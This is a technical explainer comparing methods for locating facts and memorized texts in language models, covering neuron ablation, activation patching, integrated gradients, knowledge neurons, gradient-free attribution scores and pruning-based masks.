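# Comparing methods for locating knowledge in language models when the methods were built for different purposes

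## What it means to locate knowledge in a language model

Knowledge localization is the attempt to find which parts of a trained language model are responsible for something the model knows, such as the capital of Ireland or a passage it can recite. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, which may number in the billions, until it predicts a large body of text well. No one assigns facts to particular parts of the model. The finished model completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", but its files contain no entry for Ireland that a programmer could open and correct.

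Researchers want to locate knowledge partly for practical reasons. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can reproduce private contact details from its training data word for word. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, suggest that "neural surgery" on the responsible components could make a model forget such a text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe localization as a standard first step before editing a model's facts or steering its behaviour. They also warn that localization does not explain how the model computes anything, since a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

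Researchers took most methods for locating knowledge in language models from work with other aims: explaining predictions, shrinking networks, testing causal pathways, and tracing outputs back to training data. The results therefore take different forms, and comparing them requires some agreement on what a component is and what makes it responsible for a piece of knowledge.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum

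Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and the model computes its prediction from the final state of that vector.

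The FFN works in two steps. It multiplies its input x by a matrix W and applies a non-linear function σ, which gives a hidden vector h = σ(Wx). It then multiplies h by a second matrix V to get the output o = Vh. If v_i stands for the i-th column of V and h_i for the i-th number in h, the second step is the same thing as

o = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + … = Σ h_i v_i

A neuron is one term of this sum, consisting of the activation h_i and the output weight vector v_i that it multiplies. The activation changes with the prompt and token position, while the weight vector is fixed after training. Chang and colleagues treat v_i as the place where information is stored and h_i as the coefficient that retrieves it. They cite a 2022 experiment by Dai and colleagues in which amplifying the activations of a few "knowledge neurons" made the model more likely to complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin".

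A neuron also has incoming weights, the row of W that determines when it fires. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as the pair of incoming and outgoing weight vectors, and calls them its key and value. Many recent models add a gating matrix to the FFN (a design called SwiGLU), which changes how the model computes h but not the form of the sum.

This picture assumes that the knowledge sits in the FFNs and that single neurons are sensible units. Chang and colleagues search only the FFNs, based on earlier work, so their search cannot identify an attention block. But even within the FFNs, one neuron may fire for unrelated things, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them (superposition). Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *The Knowledge Microscope* that studies of factual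 knowledge have mainly used neurons, and argue for using learned features instead, which are directions in activation space that a second network extracts. Neurons are still the most convenient unit for comparing methods, because any method that can score components can in principle score neurons.

### Facts and memorized texts

Locating knowledge also requires defining it. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a piece of knowledge from the records that express it. For example, "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", "Dublin is Ireland's capital" and a correct answer to a quiz question are all records of the same piece of knowledge. If a model completes the first sentence correctly but fails on every other wording, most people would say that it has learned a sentence rather than the fact.

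For a memorized text, the wording is what counts. Chang and colleagues split a text into a prefix and a suffix, and call it memorized if the model, given the prefix and always choosing its most probable next token, nearly reconstructs the suffix. For the Pythia models, whose training data is public, they used a prefix of 32 tokens and a suffix of 48. They required the model to predict at least 90% of the suffix tokens correctly and its own continuation to differ from the true one by at most 20 character edits. They excluded suffixes with fewer than 16 distinct tokens, which a model could continue just by repeating itself. For the largest version of GPT-2, whose training data is not public, they found 105 memorized texts by hand, including the MIT software licence, poems, web addresses and digits of pi.

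Locating a fact requires a different procedure from locating a memorized text. A localization method run on the single prompt "The capital of Ireland is" may pick out neurons that hold the fact, neurons that respond to the phrase "the capital of", or both, and its output doesn't show which. Someone looking for the fact therefore has to repeat the search over several wordings and keep the neurons that recur. The same procedure would be a mistake for a memorized poem, because the model memorized the poem's exact wording, which a paraphrase changes.

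### Taking a component away

Most ways of deciding whether a component is responsible involve changing it and measuring one number, the *target quantity*. For the Irish prompt, this could be the probability of "Dublin", the logarithm of that probability, or the logit, which is the raw score the model computes before it turns scores into probabilities. For a memorized text, Chang and colleagues use what they call the memorization loss, the average of −log P(s_t | p, s_<t) over the suffix tokens s_t, where p is the prefix and s_<t are the suffix tokens before s_t.

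With one prompt and one answer token, probability and log-probability rank the effects of removing each neuron in the same order. Over a longer text, the two rankings can differ. Suppose removing neuron A cuts the probability of one token from 0.9 to 0.001, while removing neuron B cuts ten tokens from 0.9 to 0.6 each. Summed over the text, the log-probability falls by about 6.8 for A and 4.1 for B, so A looks more important. The summed probability falls by 0.9 for A and 3.0 for B, so B looks more important.

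*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with a reference state and measuring the change. Setting h_i to zero removes the term h_i v_i from the FFN's sum, and the resulting rise in the loss can be used directly as the neuron's attribution score. *Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. One can run the model on "The capital of France is", insert an activation recorded on the Irish prompt, and see whether "Dublin" becomes more probable. Zhang and colleagues write both measurements as F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o), which is the target quantity F with the component o forced to the value õ, minus F with o left alone.

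The *reference state* is that substitute value õ. Common choices are zero, the component's average value over many prompts, and its value on one chosen prompt. The choice can determine the result. In a hypothetical example, an FFN has three neurons with output vectors of equal length, and only their direct effect on the logit of "Dublin" matters.

| Neuron | Activation, Irish prompt | Activation, French prompt | Effect on "Dublin" per unit | Drop when set to zero | Drop when set to French value |
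| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: fires when a prompt asks for a European capital | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| B: fires on "Ireland" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: fires on every prompt | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting each neuron's activation to zero ranks A first. Replacing each activation with its value on the French prompt ranks B first, because this cancels out whatever the two prompts share. Ranking neurons by the size of their activation puts C first, although C doesn't contribute to the answer. B is probably what most people have in mind when they ask where the fact about Ireland is, but A also contributes to the answer, and without it the model might output a word that isn't a capital instead of "Dublin".

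The effect of a set of neurons is not simply the sum of their individual effects. A *necessary set* is a set of components whose removal destroys the behaviour, and a *sufficient set* is one that preserves the behaviour when all other components are removed. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make the model answer "Dublin". Each is then sufficient and neither is necessary, so the answer changes only if both are removed. Scoring neurons by removing them one at a time would therefore give both a low score. Such duplication is to be expected in transformers because, according to Barez and colleagues, many components can represent and process the same information.

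Necessary components are also easy to find if necessity is the only requirement. Without the table that turns tokens into vectors, the model cannot say "Dublin" or anything else, so Chang and colleagues exclude that table from their search. The search also needs *specificity*, which means that removing the components should stop the model from saying "Dublin" but not "Paris".

Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a set of neurons is sufficient only relative to the parts of the model that the test leaves running. Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, tested sufficiency by setting all FFN neurons to zero except the ones a method had selected, and counting how many of the model's predictions stayed the same. With a small model, OPT-125m, on a fact-checking task, keeping only the highest-scoring neuron preserved 88% of the predictions,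 and keeping one random neuron preserved 87%. The attention blocks and the final classifier were still running and evidently accounted for nearly all of the preserved predictions, so the test shows very little about the highest-scoring neuron.

### Three claims behind one word

People who say a fact is located in a component may mean that the information can be read from it, that intervening on it changes the model's behaviour, or that changing its weights changes the model's knowledge. These claims are called representational, causal and editable localization, respectively, and they require different evidence.

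The usual evidence for *representational* localization is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a component's activations. If a probe can predict from layer 12 that the answer will be "Dublin", and does so for countries that were not in its training data, then layer 12 carries the information. The model may still not use it, since later layers could be unaffected by the direction that the probe found. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair probing with interventions to test whether a component affects the model's output.

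*Causal* localization uses ablation and patching, so its results depend on the chosen target quantity and reference state. It also picks out components that only pass the answer along. Suppose an attention head copies "Dublin" from the position of "Ireland" to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ablating the head removes the answer, but the head might also copy the capital of every other country, and few people would say that it stores the fact about Ireland.

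*Editable* localization concerns weights. Researchers update a restricted region of the model, then check that "The capital of Ireland is" now yields, say, "Cork", that the change holds across other wordings, and that other facts are undamaged. *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, selects the layers to edit anew for each update, based on how influential and how sensitive to factual changes they are. But a region can be easy to edit without having held the fact. With enough training, a neuron that played no part in the original answer can learn to activate on "Ireland" and make "Cork" the top prediction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines how much a successful edit proves.

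Most of the methods in the next table aim at the causal claim, or at a cheap approximation to it.

### What each kind of method was built to return

Chang and colleagues define a localization method as one that takes a model, a memorized text and a number k, and returns k% of the neurons in each layer. This percentage is called the *budget*. Hardly any of the methods borrowed for this task work this way in their original form.

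| Family | Original purpose | Native output | What must change to get ranked components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-based explanation, such as integrated gradients | Explain a prediction by its input | A score for each input word | Compute the scores for neuron activations; choose a target quantity and a reference state |
| Pruning | Make a network smaller or faster | A smaller network that still performs its task | Select for one text instead of a whole task; keep a score for each neuron instead of a yes or no |
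| Causal tracing and patching | Find where information passes through the model | A map of effects over layers and token positions | Go from layers to neurons; combine the positions into one score |
| Circuit discovery | Find the subnetwork that carries out a behaviour | A set of connections between components | Turn scores for connections into scores for components |
| Training-data attribution | Find the training examples behind a prediction | A ranked list of examples | Trace the influential examples to the neurons that they rely on |
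| Probing | Test whether information is readable | An accuracy for each layer or component | Compare small groups of neurons; check by intervention that the model uses them |

Suppose someone runs four of these methods as intended on "The capital of Ireland is". Integrated gradients gives the word "Ireland" the highest score. Pruning returns a network with a fifth of its neurons left that still answers questions about capitals. Causal tracing shows a strong effect in the middle layers at the position of "Ireland", and training-data attribution returns a sentence from an encyclopaedia. All four results could be correct, and no two of them could conflict. A word in the prompt cannot coincide with a layer or with a sentence in the training data, so we cannot compute an overlap between the results or call one closer to the truth than another.

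Methods that produce different kinds of output can be compared by converting one kind into the other, but the result then depends partly on the conversion. Yu and colleagues compared training-data attribution with neuron attribution, converting in both directions. To get neurons from the training-data methods, they took the most influential training examples for a prediction and collected the highest-scoring neuron of each. To get examples from neuron attribution, they looked for the training examples whose important neurons best matched those of the test case. The two approaches overlapped heavily in the neurons they identified but had almost no training examples in common. Some of the agreement on neurons may come from the first conversion, because it uses the neuron-attribution method to choose the neurons.

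## From explaining inputs to scoring neurons

Integrated gradients explains a model's output by its input, for example by finding the words that led a classifier to call a film review negative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in 2017 in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Within a few years researchers had adapted it to score neurons, and several groups still used versions of that score in 2025.

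### Averaging gradients along a path

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. A simple way to score an input is to multiply its value by this gradient, but this fails where the output has levelled off. In a code notebook, Potts reproduces an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is also zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

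Integrated gradients uses the average gradient over the whole way from a reference state to the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. The average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output. For a function F of many inputs, the score of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

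Here x is the actual input, x′ is the reference state, and α runs from 0 to 1, so that all inputs move together along a straight line from x′ to x. As α grows, F changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, so

Σ IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property, called completeness, means that the scores divide the total change in the output among the inputs. An input's score doesn't necessarily equal the effect of removing that input alone.

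Integrated gradients is harder to apply to text because a language model receives each word as a vector (an embedding), and most points on the line between two embeddings don't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, questioned gradients computed at such points and proposed a path that stays close to real words. But the path may matter less than the choice of reference state. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, compared the two methods again on sentiment classifiers, using BERT's "mask" token as the reference instead of the usual "pad" token. Ordinary integrated gradients improved greatly, and the discretized version no longer beat it.

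Part of this problem doesn't arise for neurons, because a neuron can take any value between zero and its actual activation. But setting every neuron in a layer to half its actual activation may still produce a state that the model never enters on real text.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, converted integrated gradients into a method for locating facts. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. For "The capital of Ireland is [blank]", the scored quantities are the activations of the FFN neurons at the position of the blank, instead of the embeddings of the words. The reference state is zero. The target quantity is P, the probability of the right answer. In the notation of the previous section, the score of neuron i is

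Attr(h_i) = h_i ∫₀¹ ∂P(αh_i)/∂h_i dα

A computer can't evaluate this integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues averaged the gradient at 20 evenly spaced values of α.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score for each prompt, then narrowed these to the ones that recurred across several prompts for the same fact. The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset of paraphrased templates, with an average of 8.63 templates for each of 34 relations such as "capital of". The paper initially required a neuron to recur in 70% of a fact's prompts, then raised or lowered that threshold by five percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons per fact, within each relation, was between two and five. The overall average of 4.13 is therefore largely a result of this procedure, and we shouldn't read it as a discovery that BERT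 stores a fact in about four neurons.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" compared the neurons it found with integrated gradients to a baseline that ranked neurons by raw activation and applied the same selection steps, which left 3.96 neurons per fact. Setting the integrated-gradients neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, against 1.5% for the baseline neurons. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31% for the integrated-gradients neurons and lowered it by 1.3% for the baseline neurons. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average under integrated gradients and 1.92 under the baseline, so ranking by activation mostly returned neurons that fire regardless of the fact.

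These results show that the gradients add something, but not whether the selected neurons hold the fact or merely promote the answer word. All the prompts about Ireland's capital share the answer "Dublin", so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" for any reason would recur in all of them. Dai and colleagues also measured activations on text from the web. The average was 0.485 when the text mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, with "Dublin" blanked out, and 0.019 when it mentioned only Ireland, with a random word blanked out. A neuron for the word "Dublin" would produce the same difference, because "Dublin" is the missing word only in the first group.

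### One neuron or the whole layer

In the formula above, P is a function of a single neuron's activation, and all other neurons keep their actual values. The integral is then an ordinary integral of a derivative, which the fundamental theorem of calculus solves:

Attr(h_i) = P(h_i) − P(0)

This is the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. So if we scale a single neuron from zero, its integrated-gradients score is exactly its ablation effect. The 20 gradients only approximate this number, which one extra run of the model would give directly.

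The other option is to scale all neurons of a layer together, which is closer to the original method. The gradient for neuron i is then evaluated at αh, where h is the layer's whole hidden vector:

Attr(h_i) = h_i ∫₀¹ ∂P(αh)/∂h_i dα

Completeness means that these scores add up to the effect of removing the entire layer's output. But an individual score is no longer the effect of ablating that neuron, because the gradient for neuron i at each step depends on the other neurons' activations, which are all scaled down too.

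To see the difference, suppose two neurons a and b both go from 0 to 1, and either is enough to produce the answer, so that F = a + b − ab. Setting a to zero while b stays at 1 changes nothing, so a scores 0 in the one-neuron version. When both grow together, with a = b = α, the gradient with respect to a is 1 − b = 1 − α, which averages 0.5, so a scores 0.5.

| How the two neurons combine | F(a, b) | Score of each neuron, scaled alone | Score of each neuron, scaled with its layer |
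| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each contributes half | (a + b)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | a + b − ab | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | ab | 1 | 0.5 |

Scaling one neuron at a time misses duplicated neurons completely, while scaling the whole layer finds them but can't tell them apart from neurons that must work together. The two versions agree if the neurons' contributions to F add up, which they rarely do when F is a probability. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the logit of "Dublin", raising its probability from 0.7% when all ten are silent to 99.3% when all ten fire. With only nine firing, the probability is still 98.2%, so each neuron scores about 0.011 when scaled alone. Scaling them together splits the full rise equally and gives each about 0.099. The closer the probability is to 100%, the less it falls when a single neuron is removed.

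It therefore matters which version a study used, and the published formulas are not a reliable guide. Dai and colleagues give the one-neuron version in both their formula and their text, but judging by their running time, their code very probably scales whole layers. The BERT model they used has 12 layers of 3,072 FFN neurons, or 36,864 in total. With 20 steps and nine prompts, scaling each neuron separately would take about 6.6 million gradient computations per fact. They report 13.3 seconds per fact, which would mean about half a million gradient computations per second. Scaling whole layers takes 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 computations, which is plausible in that time.

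Chang and colleagues write out the whole-layer version, starting from a zero vector. They say they closely follow the implementation in *knowledge neurons*, an open-source reimplementation of the method hosted on the research group EleutherAI's account. Their running times are also consistent with the whole-layer version. On one memorized text and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, integrated gradients took about 43 minutes, while removing every neuron in turn took 8.5 hours. With 20 steps per neuron, the one-neuron version would have taken at least 20 times as long as the removals, or about a week. They also tried up to 300 steps and found no improvement over 20.

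Later studies have mostly copied the one-neuron formula. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) prints it for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Two papers by Chen's group, discussed in the part after next, also print it, and one of them applies it to Gemma-2 2B, which has about 240,000 FFN neurons. Scaling each neuron separately in 20 steps would take nearly five million gradient computations per prompt, so the code probably doesn't do what the formula describes.

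The answer also affects how much the 29% drop in Dai's suppression test proves. If each score were an ablation effect, setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero would largely repeat the measurement that selected them. With whole-layer scores, the test is a separate check, because the scores don't measure the effect of setting one neuron to zero while the rest stay on.

### Decoder models, long answers and gates

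BERT can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence. Decoder models such as GPT read from left to right and predict the next token, so the prompt has to end just before the answer. This rules out many of the ParaRel templates, such as "[blank] is the capital of France". *knowledge neurons* extends the method to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo by scoring neurons at the last position of the prompt. A neuron that fires at the position of "Ireland" and passes information on from there therefore receives no score for its activity there. Dai's version has the same limitation because it scores neurons only at the position of the blank, which may partly explain why most of the neurons it found were in the topmost layers.

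The search can easily pick out neurons for something other than the intended fact, as the library's usage example shows. Its prompts include "The capital of France is [blank]" and "The Eiffel Tower is situated in [blank]", both with the answer "Paris". A neuron that recurs across these prompts is more likely to be about the city, or the word "Paris", than about which city is France's capital.

When an answer has several tokens, *knowledge neurons* computes the score once for each token and takes the mean. For "Addis Ababa", this puts much of the weight on predicting the rest of the name once its beginning is in the prompt, which a model can do without knowing anything about Ethiopia. Chang and colleagues also average over tokens, across the whole suffix of a memorized text, but this makes sense in their case because they want to locate the exact sequence.

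Li and colleagues changed the target quantity to the difference in probability between a true and a false answer. They gave models questions with one of each, labelled A and B in random order, and subtracted each neuron's score for the false label from its score for the true one, which is equivalent because integration is linear. The subtraction cancels the scores of neurons that make the model answer with a letter, whichever letter it is. They also selected neurons on half of the questions and ran their significance tests on the other half, to avoid testing neurons on the data used to select them.

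Setting 37 of the resulting neurons to zero in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 62% to 43%, while setting 37 random ones to zero left it at 62%. In four of the other five models, accuracy ended up within about a point of 50%, about what guessing would give. The neurons clearly matter for the test, but a model would also drop to 50% if it lost the ability to match an answer to its label.

Recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated FFNs, in which a neuron's activation is a product h_i = g_i u_i, where g_i is the gate after its non-linear function and u_i is a second, linear function of the input. The layer's output is still Σ h_i v_i, so one can score h_i as before. Scaling only the gates g_i gives the same scores, because h_i changes in proportion to g_i. Scaling both factors and scoring them separately gives each factor half of the neuron's score, so the neuron appears twice in the ranking.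 Scaling the gate's input, before the non-linear function, changes whole-layer scores because the hidden vector no longer moves in a straight line between the same start and end points.

Gating also changes what a negative activation means. In BERT and GPT-2, the non-linear function hardly goes below zero, so a neuron that fires strongly has a large positive activation. A gated neuron can have a large negative activation, because u_i can have either sign, and it then pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to v_i. Gradient-based scores handle this correctly, but ranking by raw activation, as in Dai's comparison, would put such a neuron at the bottom. Activation rankings for gated models therefore have to use absolute values.

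### Sequential integrated gradients

When ordinary integrated gradients explains a sentence, all its words move from the reference state to their actual embeddings at once. Enguehard argued that the sentences in between can mean something quite different from the original, and proposed moving one word at a time. The reference state for the i-th word is the full sentence with only that word replaced by "mask". The scores of that word's coordinates then sum to

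F(sentence) − F(sentence with word i masked)

This applies the derivation for single neurons to words. Before normalization, a word's score is the effect of masking that word, so the scores no longer add up to the effect of masking the whole sentence. For BERT on a sentiment dataset, with 50 steps, the sum differed from the total change by 4.82, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary method.

In Enguehard's tests, the sequential method did better than ordinary integrated gradients for most combinations of model and dataset. The tests mask the words with the highest or lowest scores and measure how the prediction changes. The sequential method has an advantage on these tests because its scores already measure the effect of masking each word, so the result doesn't show that its explanations are better in general. The method is also slow because every word needs its own integration path.

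Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, adapted this idea to neurons under the name AMIG. They make m altered copies of an m-word prompt, each with one word replaced by "mask" (for BERT-type models) or by the end-of-text token (for GPT-type models). For each copy, they use a neuron's activation on that copy as its reference state and compute integrated gradients from there to the neuron's actual activation. They add up the results for all m copies, divide by the total for all neurons in the layer, and keep the neurons above a threshold.

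In the one-neuron formula as printed, each of the m terms equals the change in probability from replacing the neuron's activation in the run on the original prompt with its activation from the altered prompt. AMIG would then be a sum of activation-patching effects. In the previous section's table, neuron A fires on requests for a European capital and neuron B fires on "Ireland". Replacing "Ireland" switches B off and replacing "capital" switches A off, so both score. A neuron that fires only when both words are present would score twice, once for each word. AMIG therefore gives higher scores to neurons that depend on several words of the prompt, as a neuron for a specific fact arguably should.

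The finite sum that Chen and colleagues give for computing the score doesn't quite match their integral. The integral multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the actual and reference activations, but the finite sum multiplies it by the actual activation alone. This may be a misprint. If their code follows the finite sum, a neuron whose activation stays the same when a word is replaced still gets a score for that word, which largely defeats the purpose of the new reference state.

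Dividing by the layer total can also change how neurons from different layers rank against each other. Suppose one neuron scores 0.01 in a layer whose scores sum to 0.02, and another scores 0.12 in a layer whose scores sum to 0.6. After division, their scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the neuron with the much smaller effect ranks higher. The division doesn't matter if one selects the same number of neurons from every layer, but Chen and colleagues apply one threshold across all layers.

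AMIG was used to look for facts that a model stores independently of language. For each fact, the search ran on prompts in several languages, with a separate threshold for each language, and kept the neurons found in all of them. This is a stricter version of Dai's recurrence test because it removes neurons tied to one language's spelling of the answer. However, many place names are spelled alike across languages, so neurons tied to those spellings could remain.

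They also searched for degenerate knowledge neurons, which are pairs where suppressing either neuron hardly lowers the probability of the answer but suppressing both lowers it a lot. They considered only neurons that already had high attribution scores. The whole-layer version gives high scores to some neurons whose removal has little effect, while the one-neuron version tends to exclude them. The existence of these pairs is therefore another hint that the code scales whole layers, but a weak one, because the reference state in the score isn't zero and the threshold applies to shares of a layer's total.

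Chen and colleagues used AMIG again in *The Knowledge Microscope*, which compares neurons with learned features on Gemma-2 models. They chose it as the best available way to find knowledge neurons, and reported that ablating one feature lowered the answer's probability about three times as much as ablating one neuron. They ablated the neurons by setting them to zero, but AMIG had selected them for the effect of moving them to their values on an altered prompt. This difference could explain part of the neurons' smaller effect.

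### Scores without gradients

All of these methods need many runs of the model. The cheapest alternative is to look at how much each neuron writes into the residual stream. Chang and colleagues use the score

A(i) = (1/T) Σ_t |h_{i,t}| ‖v_i‖

where h_{i,t} is the neuron's activation when the model predicts token t of a memorized suffix, T is the number of suffix tokens, and ‖v_i‖ is the length of the output weight vector. The product |h_{i,t}| ‖v_i‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output. A single run yields the scores of all neurons, which took 0.3 seconds for the text on which integrated gradients took 43 minutes.

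This score has no target quantity, so on the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", each neuron gets the same score whether one is looking for "Dublin" or "Cork". A neuron that strongly suppresses "Dublin" also scores as high as one that promotes it equally strongly. For a memorized text, the suffix tokens enter the calculation only as input for predicting later tokens.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that takes the answer into account and still needs only one run. At any layer, one can multiply the residual stream by the matrix that the model uses at the very end to turn its state into logits, and read off a provisional prediction. Their score for a neuron is the rise in the log-probability of the answer w when the neuron's output is added to the stream:

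Imp(i) = log p(w | x + h_i v_i) − log p(w | x)

Here x is the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, after the layer's attention block has added its output. If e_w is the row of the final matrix that belongs to w, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all logits, the score can be rewritten as

Imp(i) = h_i (e_w · v_i) − [log Z(x + h_i v_i) − log Z(x)]

The first term is how much the neuron adds to the answer's own logit. The second subtracts the neuron's effect on all tokens together. Yu and Ananiadou show why the subtraction is needed using a four-token vocabulary with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises the first token's probability from 0.03 to 0.20. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, even though it adds twice as much to the first token's logit, because the extra 3 goes to every token.

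Using the logarithm of the probability also affects which neurons are selected. In earlier layers, the provisional probability of the answer is usually tiny. A neuron that raises it from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes the answer ten times as likely but adds only 0.0009 to its probability. In Llama-7B, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31, ranking by the increase in plain probability selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while ranking by the increase in log probability also selected neurons from as early as layer 17.

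They compared their score with seven others that need no gradients, on questions from the TriviaQA dataset whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used only questions where the model ranked the right answer among its top ten predictions, which left 1,350 for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question, they used each score to select ten FFN neurons from the whole model, set those neurons' parameters to zero and ran the model again. The lower the probability of the right answer afterwards, the better they rated the score.

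| Neurons ranked by | Probability, GPT2-large | Log-probability, GPT2-large | Probability, Llama-7B | Log-probability, Llama-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing removed) | 7.1% | −3.15 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | −4.06 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | −3.91 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | −3.92 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
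| Activation size × 1/rank of the answer | 4.0% | −3.80 | 13.0% | −3.06 |
| 1/rank of the answer | 5.8% | −3.40 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
| Length of weight vector | 7.1% | −3.14 | 21.3% | −2.25 |
| Activation size × length of weight vector | 8.1% | −3.06 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
| Activation size | 8.6% | −3.10 | 22.9% | −2.35 |

"Rank of the answer" means its place in the list of tokens that the neuron's weight vector promotes most.

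The scores that ignore the answer failed. Removing the neurons with the largest outputs slightly raised the average probability of the right answer, presumably because many of them were supporting other tokens. Among scores that take the answer into account, the choice matters much less. The log-probability increase performed best on every measure, but on GPT2-large the best three scores are only 0.3 percentage points apart. Removing ten of the roughly 350,000 neurons in Llama-7B cut the probability of the right answer by more than half. The measurements don't include the effect on other answers, though, so the ten neurons found for "Dublin" could be ones the model needs for any capital.

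The comparison also leaves out integrated gradients and exact ablation, which Yu and Ananiadou thought would take too much computation to run on every neuron. Those methods would probably have picked different neurons, because they include effects that pass through later layers. The log-probability increase measures only a neuron's direct effect on the provisional prediction. If a neuron in layer 5 only switches on another neuron in layer 25 that promotes "Dublin", removing either one removes the answer, but only the layer 25 neuron gets a high score.

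Yu and Ananiadou therefore call the neurons they find with their score "value neurons" and search separately for the "query neurons" that activate them. A value neuron fires when the residual stream, which is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, matches the neuron's incoming weights. To find query neurons, they take the inner product of each earlier neuron's output with those weights and rank the earlier neurons by the result. This works for an FFN without a gate, which is how they write the layer. Llama-7B has gated FFNs, in which two sets of incoming weights determine each activation, so an inner product with one set captures only part of what activates the neuron. Yu and Ananiadou found that intervening on about 300 value neurons, or on about 1,000 query neurons, could change the final prediction substantially.

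## From shrinking networks to finding the neurons behind one text

Pruning removes weights or neurons from a trained network to find a small subnetwork that performs a task nearly as well as the full network. Testing every subnetwork is infeasible, since even 100 neurons have more than 10^30 subsets. Some pruning methods therefore multiply each component by a mask value, where 1 leaves the component unchanged and 0 removes it. They then use gradient descent to lower as many mask values as possible without losing much performance.

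Chang and colleagues adapted two of these methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, to find the neurons behind a single memorized text. Both search for a small set of neurons with which the model can still recite the text.

### Slimming

Slimming comes from a 2017 method for shrinking convolutional networks, which mostly process images. In the adapted version, each FFN activation h_i becomes m_i h_i, where m_i is the neuron's mask value. The model's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the mask values, so as to minimize

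ℓ(x, m) + λ Σ_l ‖m^l‖₁

Here ℓ is the memorization loss on the text x, m^l holds the mask values of layer l, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The L1 norm ‖m^l‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and Chang and colleagues clip every mask value to between 0 and 1, so the penalty is λ times the sum of all mask values. They start every m_i at 1, which leaves the model unmodified, and use the trained m_i as the neuron's attribution score.

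Lowering m_i slightly reduces the penalty by λ per unit and adds −∂ℓ/∂m_i per unit to the loss. With long enough training, m_i stays at 1 if −∂ℓ/∂m_i remains above λ, falls to 0 if it remains below λ, and otherwise settles where the two are equal.

When all mask values are 1, the gradient ∂ℓ/∂m_i equals the neuron's activation times its gradient, summed over token positions. This product is close to zero where the output has levelled off, which is usually the case for a memorized text because the model already gives nearly every token a high probability. At first, the penalty therefore lowers most mask values at about the same rate. Once enough neurons have been weakened, the loss starts to rise, and the gradients begin to distinguish the neurons that the text depends on from the rest. Integrated gradients leaves the flat region in a similar way, but along a fixed straight line.

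### Hard Concrete

Slimming leaves most mask values between 0 and 1, whereas a test of the selected neurons either keeps or removes each one. Chang and colleagues point out this mismatch, and Hard Concrete reduces it by making the mask nearly binary.

The method comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017). The L0 norm of a mask is the number of its non-zero values, which is what pruning ultimately wants to reduce. But a count gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a small change in a mask value doesn't change it. Hard Concrete therefore draws each mask value at random and uses gradient descent to adjust the distribution it comes from. For neuron i, with a trainable parameter m_i > 0, the sampling works as follows:

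u_i ~ Uniform(0, 1)

m̂_i = sigmoid( [log(u_i / (1 − u_i)) + log m_i] / β )

m̄_i = min(1, max(0, m̂_i (ζ − γ) + γ))

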